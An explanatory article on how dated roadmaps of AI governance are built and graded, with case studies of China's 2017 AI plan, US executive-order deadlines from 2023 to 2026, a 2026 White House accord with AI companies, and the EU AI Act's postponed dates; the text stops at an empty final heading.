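# Dated roadmaps of AI governance: how they are built and how they are tested

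## What a dated roadmap is and how one is built

A dated roadmap of AI governance is an ordered set of expected institutional events, each with a date or period. AI governance covers the rules and standards for artificial intelligence, including the practices that AI companies adopt for themselves. Each event, called a milestone, might be a parliament passing a law, a treaty becoming binding, a standards body publishing a document, or a company's trustees appointing a director. Governments issue roadmaps as plans, legislators write them into statutes, and forecasters and advocates publish them as predictions, proposals or stories. Several roadmaps have now reached their dates, so readers can compare the expected events with what happened.

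The institutions come into being in different ways. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty binds those states only once it enters into force, which may require a set number of ratifications. A framework convention is a broad treaty that leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) uses the UN climate convention to explain this form. Governments can also settle for "soft law", meaning declarations, codes and resolutions that are not legally binding.

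A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out agreed terms, methods or requirements, such as how a company should manage the risks of an AI system. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A corporate trust here means a legal arrangement in which trustees hold shares or voting rights in a company for a stated purpose, not for their own profit. They may be able to choose some of the company's directors. Such a trust can start work without government action, so its milestones depend mostly on the company's own documents.

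### Four kinds of date

Take an invented case. A country plans to open a national AI inspectorate, and in January 2027 four different dates are in circulation.

- **Forecast date.** An analyst puts a 60% chance on the inspectorate opening by the end of 2029.
- **Target date.** The responsible minister wants it open by the end of June 2028.
- **Legal deadline.** An act of parliament obliges the government to open it by 1 January 2029.
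- **Scenario date.** A researcher writes a story in which an accident at a data centre pushes the government into opening it in October 2028.

The inspectorate opens at the end of February 2029. Only the analyst had made a claim about what would probably happen, so a reviewer who scored all four dates as predictions would count one success and three failures, and might wrongly conclude that nobody can predict when institutions will open. The minister never claimed that June 2028 was likely. She may have picked it to hurry her officials while privately giving it one chance in four, so her missed target is evidence about delivery, not foresight. The government failed to comply with a legal deadline. The researcher named October because the story needed a specific month. The analyst was right, but a single success is weak evidence for the analyst's forecast, since a rival who had said 95% would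 have been right too.

Counting a met target as a correct forecast is just as harmful, because a ministry can set itself an easy target and meet it without any skill at forecasting.

The different dates do affect one another. A deadline with consequences makes events more likely to happen close to it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes a classroom survey in which students reported finishing about 73% of their projects on the day of the deadline, and about 68% later than they had expected. For those students, the deadline predicted the finishing date better than their own forecasts did. But a legislature, unlike a student, often faces no penalty for missing its own deadline. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881. A depression and political changes intervened, and workers drove the last spike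 in 1885.

Some milestones have a trigger, an event that starts or completes them, instead of a calendar date. For example, a treaty might enter into force ninety days after the tenth ratification. To estimate that date, a forecaster has to predict when the tenth ratification will happen.

### Choosing, ordering and dating the milestones

Building a dated roadmap starts with choosing events that leave a public trace, such as "the subcommittee publishes the standard" rather than "international cooperation deepens". The next step is to order the events by working out what must exist before each one can happen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a clear example in a proposed agreement on advanced AI chips. Governments would first set up a registry that gives every such chip a unique identity, because audits of who holds the chips depend on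 it. They could then carry out those audits, later require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agreement.

A milestone cannot come earlier than its prerequisite, so slippage (the time between a milestone's first announced date and its actual one) passes down the chain unless the schedule has slack. The probability of completing the chain also falls with each uncertain step. If negotiators have a 60% chance of agreeing a treaty text by 2029, and an agreed text has a 50% chance of entering into force by 2031, that route to a treaty in force by 2031 has a 30% chance. Authors who judge each step likely may therefore not notice that their roadmap as a whole is unlikely.

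After setting the dates, the author writes a resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether a milestone has been met, including which source settles the question. The author has to write it before the outcome is known, because afterwards people will know which reading suits them.

### How authors arrive at their dates

People who set dates for their own projects usually set them too early. Buehler and colleagues describe this planning fallacy as being confident that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given for everything going as badly as it possibly could.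 The averages understate the delays because they exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

In the same experiment, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer tended to do so. A roadmap's dates may likewise all be too early while the relative waiting times are still informative.

The usual explanation is that planners take an "inside view", imagining the steps of the project in front of them without asking how long comparable projects took. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, applies this explanation to large public and private projects. Proponents of public plans may also offer optimistic dates on purpose to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues mention.

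Forecasters can correct for optimism by using **historical durations**. They collect similar past events and start from how long those took. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their predictions with their own past experience, the optimism disappeared. The method can also produce overestimates, since outside observers in a further experiment expected other people to take longer than they did. Finding comparable events is the harder problem. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) note in *Backward planning* that the method suits the fairly rare situations in which a class of comparable projects is easy to identify.

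Belfield's main precedent for international AI institutions is nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed about a decade later, and states agreed on a model for inspections thirteen years after the agency's founding. If an AI agency opened in 2030 and kept to those intervals, its companion treaty would arrive around 2040 and its inspection rules around 2043. A single case can't show how much such intervals vary, and these dates depend mostly on the choice of nuclear energy over, say, aviation as the precedent.

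In **backcasting**, the author fixes a desired future and works back to the present, asking at each point what must already have happened. Suppose the goal is a treaty in force by the end of 2030. If ratification takes eighteen months and negotiation two years (both figures invented), governments must begin negotiating by mid-2027. Energy researchers developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for questions thirty to fifty years out. New Zealand's DPMC, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, recommends it to officials as a workshop exercise that ends in an action plan with steps, events and decisions on a timeline.

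Sources differ on whether working backwards cures optimism. DPMC warns that people remain prone to it. Wiese and colleagues ran four experiments in which people planned ordinary tasks forwards or backwards, and the backward planners consistently predicted later finishing dates. Only one experiment compared those predictions with actual finishing times. In that experiment the bias vanished among backward planners, because they predicted later dates but did not finish any later. The participants were individuals with personal projects and known deadlines, so the result is weak evidence about forty governments. In any case, backcasting produces target dates, the latest dates at which steps can happen if the goal is to be met. These are forecasts only if the author also believes the goal will be met, and authors easily start treating targets as forecasts.

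**Expert panels** can produce forecast dates, classically through the Delphi method. Experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Keeping them separate is meant to stop the result from being decided by persuasive talkers or by people's reluctance to abandon a position they have taken in public. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the first big exercise of this type, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Eighty-two experts in six panels answered up to four questionnaires, about two months apart. On the science panel, each expert spread probabilities over a series of future periods for every item. From these the researchers worked out the year by which that expert thought the event had an even chance of happening. They reported the panel's median year and its quartiles,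 which bound the middle half of the answers.

The panel's dates could change a great deal when a question was reworded. For the widespread use of personality-changing drugs, the median year was 2050 in the first round of dating. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the question was ambiguous and rephrased it, and the median fell to 2000. After another rephrasing and a summary of the minority's reasons, it fell to 1983. The 67-year shift over two rounds shows that the date was not firm, though Gordon and Helmer did not claim to know how much of the shift came from the wording, since the panel was small and its membership had changed between rounds.

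Agreement within a panel is also a poor sign of accuracy. Dalkey, in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions converge mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rises with further rounds in cases where it can be checked. A forecast for a date decades away can't be checked when it is made. The 1964 population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, published by RAND, notes that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The study's automation panel also dated an international institution. It expected agreements guaranteeing a minimum living standard to the world's population, paid for by automated production, with a median year of 2024 and quartiles of 2018 and 2100. No such agreement exists, but that does little to refute the panel, because the median is of years by which panelists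 gave the event an even chance, so it could still happen later, and the upper quartile is 74 years away.

Panels also have trouble separating what they want from what they expect. When the automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment, its average scores for desirability and probability rose and fell together. That may be because governments adopt good ideas, or because the panelists' hopes influenced their estimates. In a recent panel on AI governance, the two ratings diverged. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a variant that maps disagreements rather than pushing for consensus, with 29 European experts in mid-2024. The experts rated the statement that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. In the first round, with 22 respondents, 86% called this desirable or very desirable,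 but only about 28% called it likely or very likely.

**Forecasting markets and tournaments** collect probabilities directly. In a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays one dollar if a milestone happens by a given day, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. In a tournament, participants submit probabilities and the organisers score them later. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists both among the ways to date progress in AI itself, along with historical trends, expert surveys and the track record of earlier predictions. A major advantage of both is that someone has to write a resolution criterion before the question opens. But obscure institutional questions attract few participants, a badly drafted criterion can settle a question on a technicality, and traders dislike locking up money for a decade, which distorts the price of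 distant events. Each question also covers only one date, so to find the year by which a milestone has an even chance of happening, organisers have to ask about 2028, 2030, 2035 and so on.

**Narrative scenarios** follow a single course of events, sometimes month by month. They show how events depend on one another, because the writer has to explain how each leads to the next. But adding detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. If each of ten successive steps has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, there is a 35% chance that all ten happen, and a lower chance that they happen in the right months. Wiese and colleagues describe the scenarios people build when planning as idealised and oversimplified, focusing on success and leaving out interruptions. For a treaty, these interruptions include elections, wars and lost votes.

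### Proposals with an order but no dates

Much of the literature on AI institutions avoids these errors by leaving out the dates. Belfield proposes four institutions for "frontier" AI, the most advanced models of the day: national regulation that applies above a threshold of computing power, an international agency modelled on the IAEA, the chip agreement described above, and a development project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. He lays out a "stylized path" to each, with eighteen numbered phases in total. He gives a completion year for only one phase, in which government AI safety institutes would evaluate the next generation of models over 2025. The rest happen "over time" or "in time", and he writes that building the institutions may take years or decades. He is much more willing to date the technology, and says another 10,000-fold increase in the computing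 power behind the largest models is possible by 2030.

Leaving the later phases undated is defensible, because they depend on political decisions that nobody has yet taken, and a made-up year would add false precision. An undated sequence can still be wrong, for instance if governments sign a chip treaty before any agency exists to back it. But it sets no deadline, so if no agency has opened by 2035, the delay will not make Belfield's paper wrong.

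Scholefield and colleagues also leave out dates, though their subject is a single treaty. Under their proposal, AI models above a computing threshold would undergo audits, and states would have to pause a model's development if safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. They give no year for the treaty itself and no event that would trigger it. They do give a rough order by separating measures that governments could take fairly soon, such as security audits and customer checks by cloud providers, from those that need more research, such as tracking features built into chips.

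Their review also describes a dispute over binding treaties. Some researchers want them, while others consider them infeasible "in the short to medium term" and would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary rules. The dispute persists because neither position includes a date by which it could be shown wrong. If both sides gave probabilities for the same treaty by the same date, they could see how much they disagree, which might be very little. Scholefield and colleagues also report a suggestion from the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that a framework convention on AI should list its possible protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them, which would give the treaty its own dated roadmap.

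### Rewriting "a global AI treaty by 2030"

Almost every word in this milestone is open to argument. "By 2030" may mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Treaty" may include a text that governments have signed but that does not yet bind them. "Global" is even less clear. Scholefield and colleagues hold that a treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, whereas Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024 that Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, so on a generous reading the milestone was met six years early. The statement in Ojanen and colleagues' survey was looser still, since it accepted either treaties or "governance bodies" and required only that they be "robust".

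A testable version could run as follows:

> By the end of 31 December 2030, a treaty that is mainly about artificial intelligence and places binding obligations on states is in force for the United States, China and at least 48 other UN member states. The depositary's public list of parties, as of 31 January 2031, determines whether this happened.

The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's official text and records who has joined. For many multilateral treaties, it is the UN Secretary-General. The extra month allows for slow paperwork. Under this wording, declarations and signatures without ratification do not count. A framework convention counts even before its protocols are agreed, as long as it already obliges states to do something about AI.

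The number 48 is arbitrary, and a different author might choose 10 or 100. Each choice changes the probability, so the author has to settle the wording before estimating it. Adding an easier milestone on the same path, such as a treaty text open for signature by the same day, also helps show partial progress.

A precise criterion can exclude important events. A binding agreement between only the United States and China would fail this test, although it might matter more than a weak treaty with fifty parties. An author who thinks such an agreement is plausible should give it a separate milestone with its own criterion and date.

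## Government plans: China's 2017 targets and US deadlines from 2023 to 2026

Governments usually publish target dates and legal deadlines rather than forecasts, and some set more precise dates than others. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set goals for AI governance for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In October 2023 US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 90, 150 or 270 days to complete its tasks.

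### China's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* is mainly an industrial policy. Its headline numbers concern the size of China's core AI industry, which was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. Each stage also includes a short governance goal. In translation, they are roughly:

- **By 2020:** initially establish ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas.
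- **By 2025:** initially establish a system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies, and form the capability to assess and control AI security.
- **By 2030:** build a more complete system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies.

The three target years, 2020, 2025 and 2030, are also the final years of China's 13th, 14th and 15th five-year plans. The planners probably chose them to match those plans rather than by estimating how long it would take to write AI rules.

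A later chapter of the plan describes what the rules should cover, calling for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and faster work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. But it gives no dates for these items, and the dated goals do not name any law, agency or document.

By the end of 2020 China had adopted several measures that fit the first goal. In April 2018 three ministries issued trial rules for testing self-driving vehicles on public roads. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight governance principles, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility. A regulation on online audio and video, in force from January 2020, required providers to label realistic fake footage made with deep learning. Since the goal covered only "some areas", most graders would call it met.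 A grader who read the goal literally might not, because the State Council had asked for "ethical norms" and the committee had published "governance principles". The committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021, about nine months late.

Regulation sped up in the next five years. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led most of it, usually together with other agencies:

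| In force from | Measure | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Users can switch off personalised recommendations; providers with influence over public opinion register their algorithms |
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) | Providers label content that could mislead the public |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Services that could sway public opinion undergo a security assessment and register |
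| September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Visible labels, plus hidden ones in a file's metadata |

The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024, which is some evidence that it can assess and control AI.

China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan omitted the draft and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

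### Two verdicts on "initially establish"

The Chinese phrase translated as "initially establish" is *chubu jianli*, which suggests a first, rough version to be improved later. The 2025 goal does not define how much has to exist, so people could reach opposite conclusions about whether it was met.

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue rules that rank below both. A strict grader takes "laws and regulations" to mean the top two tiers and requires at least one instrument devoted to AI in each. All four measures in the table come from agencies, so on this reading China missed the goal.

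Read leniently, the goal required China to have binding AI rules, published ethical norms and a procedure for assessing AI services. China had all three by August 2023, more than two years early.

An intermediate reading would accept any national law with provisions on AI. The Personal Information Protection Law, which has regulated automated decisions since November 2021, would be enough. If the law has to mention AI by name, the best candidate is an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee adopted it on 28 October 2025, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the target year ended, so it meets the target only if the deadline applies to adoption rather than entry into force.

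The lenient reading is closer to the text, since the State Council asked for a first version and never promised a single comprehensive law. But it makes the goal so easy that meeting it is weak evidence of foresight. In 2017 anyone could have predicted that a government with several active regulators would issue some AI rules within eight years. The plan's predictions about which subjects would come first were more informative, but less accurate. It singled out vehicles and robots, whereas the agencies' most developed rules concern online content and algorithms. The regulator published its first draft on generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, so a new product influenced the timing more than a target set in 2017 did.

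The 2030 goal of a "more complete" system will be even harder to fail, because the phrase sets no threshold and almost any rule added after 2025 makes the system more complete.

### Biden's order: tasks due in days

By contrast, Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave most tasks a responsible official, a product and a deadline in days. For example, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI. Some deadlines depended on other events. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days of that guidance, so a delay at OMB would have moved their deadline too.

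The number of tasks depended on who counted them. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI built a public tracker with 150 requirements, while the Congressional Research Service described more than 100 actions by over 50 federal bodies. A completion rate is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever calculates it also publishes the list of tasks.

The White House announced after 90, 180 and 270 days that agencies had completed every action due by then. After a year, it reported that they had completed more than one hundred actions, all on schedule. Some of the best-known documents came out on the last permitted day. OMB issued its guidance on 28 March 2024, day 150, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guide to the risks of generative AI on 26 July, day 270. Similarly, the students in Buehler and colleagues' survey tended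 to finish on the day of the deadline.

Outsiders confirmed part of this record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 requirements on management and staffing and found in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Stanford's researchers credited the government with swift progress in the first 90 days, but they could not check every task from public documents. For the tasks they could not check, the only evidence of completion is the government's own statement. For instance, nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, but the government did not publish them.

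The wording also made some tasks easier than they looked. The Commerce Department had 90 days to *propose* a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It met that milestone in January 2024, but a year later the rule was still not final, so no cloud company had to do anything differently.

### Done on time and still in place

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

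The revocation did not make any completed task late, nor did it undo all of them. Four examples show the range:

| Task | Due | Completion | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of a shared computing resource for AI researchers | 28 January 2024 | Launched 24 January 2024 | Continued |
| Reports to the government from developers of the most powerful models | 28 January 2024 | White House reported the requirement in effect by 29 January 2024 | Ended; Commerce never finished a permanent rule it had proposed in September 2024 |
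| OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI | 28 March 2024 | Issued that day | Replaced in April 2025; the new version kept chief AI officers |
| NIST guide to generative AI risks | 26 July 2024 | Published that day | Remained available as voluntary guidance |

According to the White House, agencies completed all four on time. Two survived intact, one survived in a changed form and one disappeared. A single grade would hide either that the work was done on time or that some of it was lost. Timeliness measures whether officials could deliver within a year under a president who wanted them to, but survival depends largely on whether the next president agrees, which many of those officials could not influence.

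The two also call for different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in October 2023 wanted to estimate the chance that an institution created by the order would exist at the end of 2025. Using invented numbers, say she gave it a 95% chance of being created on time, gave the order a 50% chance of surviving the 2024 election, and expected 20% of such institutions to outlive a revocation. Her estimate should have been 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 57%. If she had looked only at the agencies' record of meeting deadlines, her estimate would have been close to 95%.

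A survival score needs its own date, since every institution survives if the check comes early enough. It also needs a rule for how much credit to give a replacement. In 2021, China's ministries replaced their 2018 trial rules for self-driving vehicles with a version that also covered demonstration services, and it would be odd to count that as a failure to survive. OMB's 2025 replacement is less clear, because it kept the officers but changed the safeguards that agencies had to apply.

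### How often US agencies meet deadlines

Biden's agencies did unusually well by historical standards. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of its congressional deadlines. The Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required regulators to write hundreds of rules. By July 2013, 279 of the act's rulemaking deadlines had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and regulators had met 107 of them (38%) with final rules.

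Earlier AI mandates also had a poor record. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) covers 45 requirements from two executive orders of Trump's first term and a 2020 law. Using public information, the researchers could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of them. The actual share may be higher, since agencies may have done the work without publishing anything. The figure counts tasks completed late as well as those completed on time.

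These figures can't be averaged into one base rate because the tasks differ so much. To issue a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, and prepare for lawsuits. Many tasks in Biden's order required only a report, a plan, a meeting or a proposal. The Dodd–Frank figure is therefore a better starting point for estimating when a new AI rule will be final, and the record of Biden's order is a better guide to when a report will be ready.

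Deadlines also change what agencies produce. Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) notes that an agency in a hurry may skip public comment, gather less evidence, or neglect work that has no deadline. The clearest measurements come from the Food and Drug Administration, which has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those periods later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings. A grader who recorded only the approval dates would have seen the effect on timing but missed the apparent effect on safety. AI evaluations completed on the last permitted day might have similar problems, though nobody has measured this.

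Deadlines in statutes and executive orders also differ in who can enforce them. If an agency misses a statutory deadline, people harmed by the delay can often ask a court to order it to act. Executive orders usually rule this out. Trump's AI orders of December 2025 and June 2026 both state that they create no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The president can press his officials to meet a deadline in an order, but he can also let it pass.

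### Trump's AI orders of 2025 and 2026

Trump continued to set deadlines in days. Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden-era guidance, and the revision came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The same order gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an AI action plan to him. The White House published the plan on 23 July, but the order required only submission, so the advisers may well have been on time. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the plan identifies nearly a hundred federal actions. The Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific discovery, had similar deadlines. According to TRT World, the Department of Energy had 90 days to map the government's computing resources and 120 days to identify the first datasets and AI models to use.

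The order of 11 December 2025 provides a better test, because it required agencies to produce difficult legal documents. Its purpose was to stop US states from regulating AI in ways the administration considered excessive. The text, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains four tasks with fixed deadlines, one with a trigger and one with no date:

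| Task | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Created by 9 January |
| Commerce Department publishes an evaluation of state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not completed or announced by 24 April |
| Commerce Department ties some broadband funding to states' AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not completed or announced by 24 April |
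| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposal released 1 July; still a proposal on 3 August |
| Federal Communications Commission opens a proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws | Countdown not started by 24 April |
| White House advisers prepare a recommendation for legislation | None | Published in March 2026 |

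The evidence for the task force is a news report of 9 January cited in Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on the three tasks due in March. An FTC spokesman told the outlet in April that the commission's statement would come out "very soon". The document that appeared more than two months later was only a proposal, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* shows. In early August, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) were still urging the commission to withdraw it in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. The order required the FTC to "issue" a statement. The FTC was 112 days late if a proposal counts; otherwise, the statement was still outstanding on 3 August, 145 days after the deadline.

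Agencies met one of the four fixed deadlines, compared with a reported 100% under Biden's order. The difficulty of the tasks explains the gap at least as much as the change of president does. The task completed on time, setting up a task force, mostly meant assigning lawyers. The other three required new legal positions that opponents were likely to challenge, and Axios called them "tough assignments on a tight timeline". The advisers, who had no deadline, published their recommendation in the month when those three tasks were due. It was a four-page list of priorities for Congress, which again suggests that the type of product matters more than whether it has a deadline.

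The Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that Trump had singled out in the order had been repealed by July 2026. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the repeal came before the FTC's proposal targeted the law. The administration had therefore got part of what it wanted while its own milestones were late, but that alone does not show that the order caused the repeal.

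On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, after a postponement reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, and the final text reduced this to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets clear deadlines but leaves some of the tasks unclear. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, and an outsider could check whether it exists. The Secretary of War also had 30 days to "prioritize" the defence of his department's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which is as hard to grade as "initially establish".

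The order's main governance task was to create a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that the government sets. Officials had 60 days, until Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

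The framework was probably finished on time or within two days. The order told officials to design it, not to publish it, so they did not miss the deadline by keeping it secret. But nobody outside the process can check whether the document contains what the order required. A roadmap author who wants a checkable milestone would have to write "publishes a framework", and that milestone was still unmet in mid-October.

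### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The newest US dates apply to companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

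The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Ashley Gold of the news site Semafor reported the new deadlines first. A passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes them as "official deadlines for four central goals" of a nonbinding accord. The White House published its own statement on X that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments from it, which appear below with evidence that could settle each one:

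| Due | Commitment by each company | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company identifies the team and who leads it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company or the auditor confirms a signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document that contains dates |
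| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The text of the standards, or the auditor's confirmation that they apply |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check the company's compliance | The date of the meeting and the members who attended |

All five commitments were still open in early December. Across six companies, they make 30 tests. These tests are not independent, because a company that meets one commitment will probably meet the others and all six face the same political pressure.

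According to the official statement quoted by Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee never met could still say that it had aimed to. The Phoenix news portal's (凤凰网) Chinese summary of Semafor's article, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), reports instead that the companies promised to establish independent committees by that date. A company that already had a suitable committee would pass that test without holding a meeting. The official statement is the better basis for grading.

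According to the same summary, nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor. Companies could therefore meet the January deadline with standards of very different scope. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The milestone covers only the start of an audit, much as Commerce only had to propose a rule under Biden's order.

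Most of the December commitments will probably be declared met. The companies agreed to the dates only four weeks ahead, and any company that already had a safety team or an outside evaluator may need to do little more than announce it. Meeting most of the deadlines would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had changed anything. Missed deadlines would be more informative, as would published findings from an auditor, but none of the deadlines requires those findings.

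The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A grader should therefore decide before February whether a report alone would be enough, or whether the task force must also recommend what the government should do.

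## The EU AI Act's calendar and its late standards

The European Union wrote its roadmap into law in the AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and legislators scheduled its duties to begin in stages over the next three years. These dates bind companies as well as officials, and only new legislation can change them. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. One of the main reasons they gave was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

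### The original dates and the current ones

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of stand-alone systems, such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of one of those products. The table is based on the law firm Cooley's comparison of old and new deadlines.

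| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
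| At least one "sandbox", a supervised testing scheme, in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission and national authorities started enforcement on the planned day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duties of general-purpose model developers had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not fine developers before August 2026.

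The dates that held are weak evidence of good planning. A duty in a statute starts to apply on the stated day unless legislators intervene, even if nobody is ready for it. For example, the Act's chapter on governance applied from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their supervisory authorities. Several had not done so by early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A grader who checked only whether the chapter applied would have recorded a success, so a better milestone would have been "All 27 member states have designated an authority".

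### Why companies were waiting for standards

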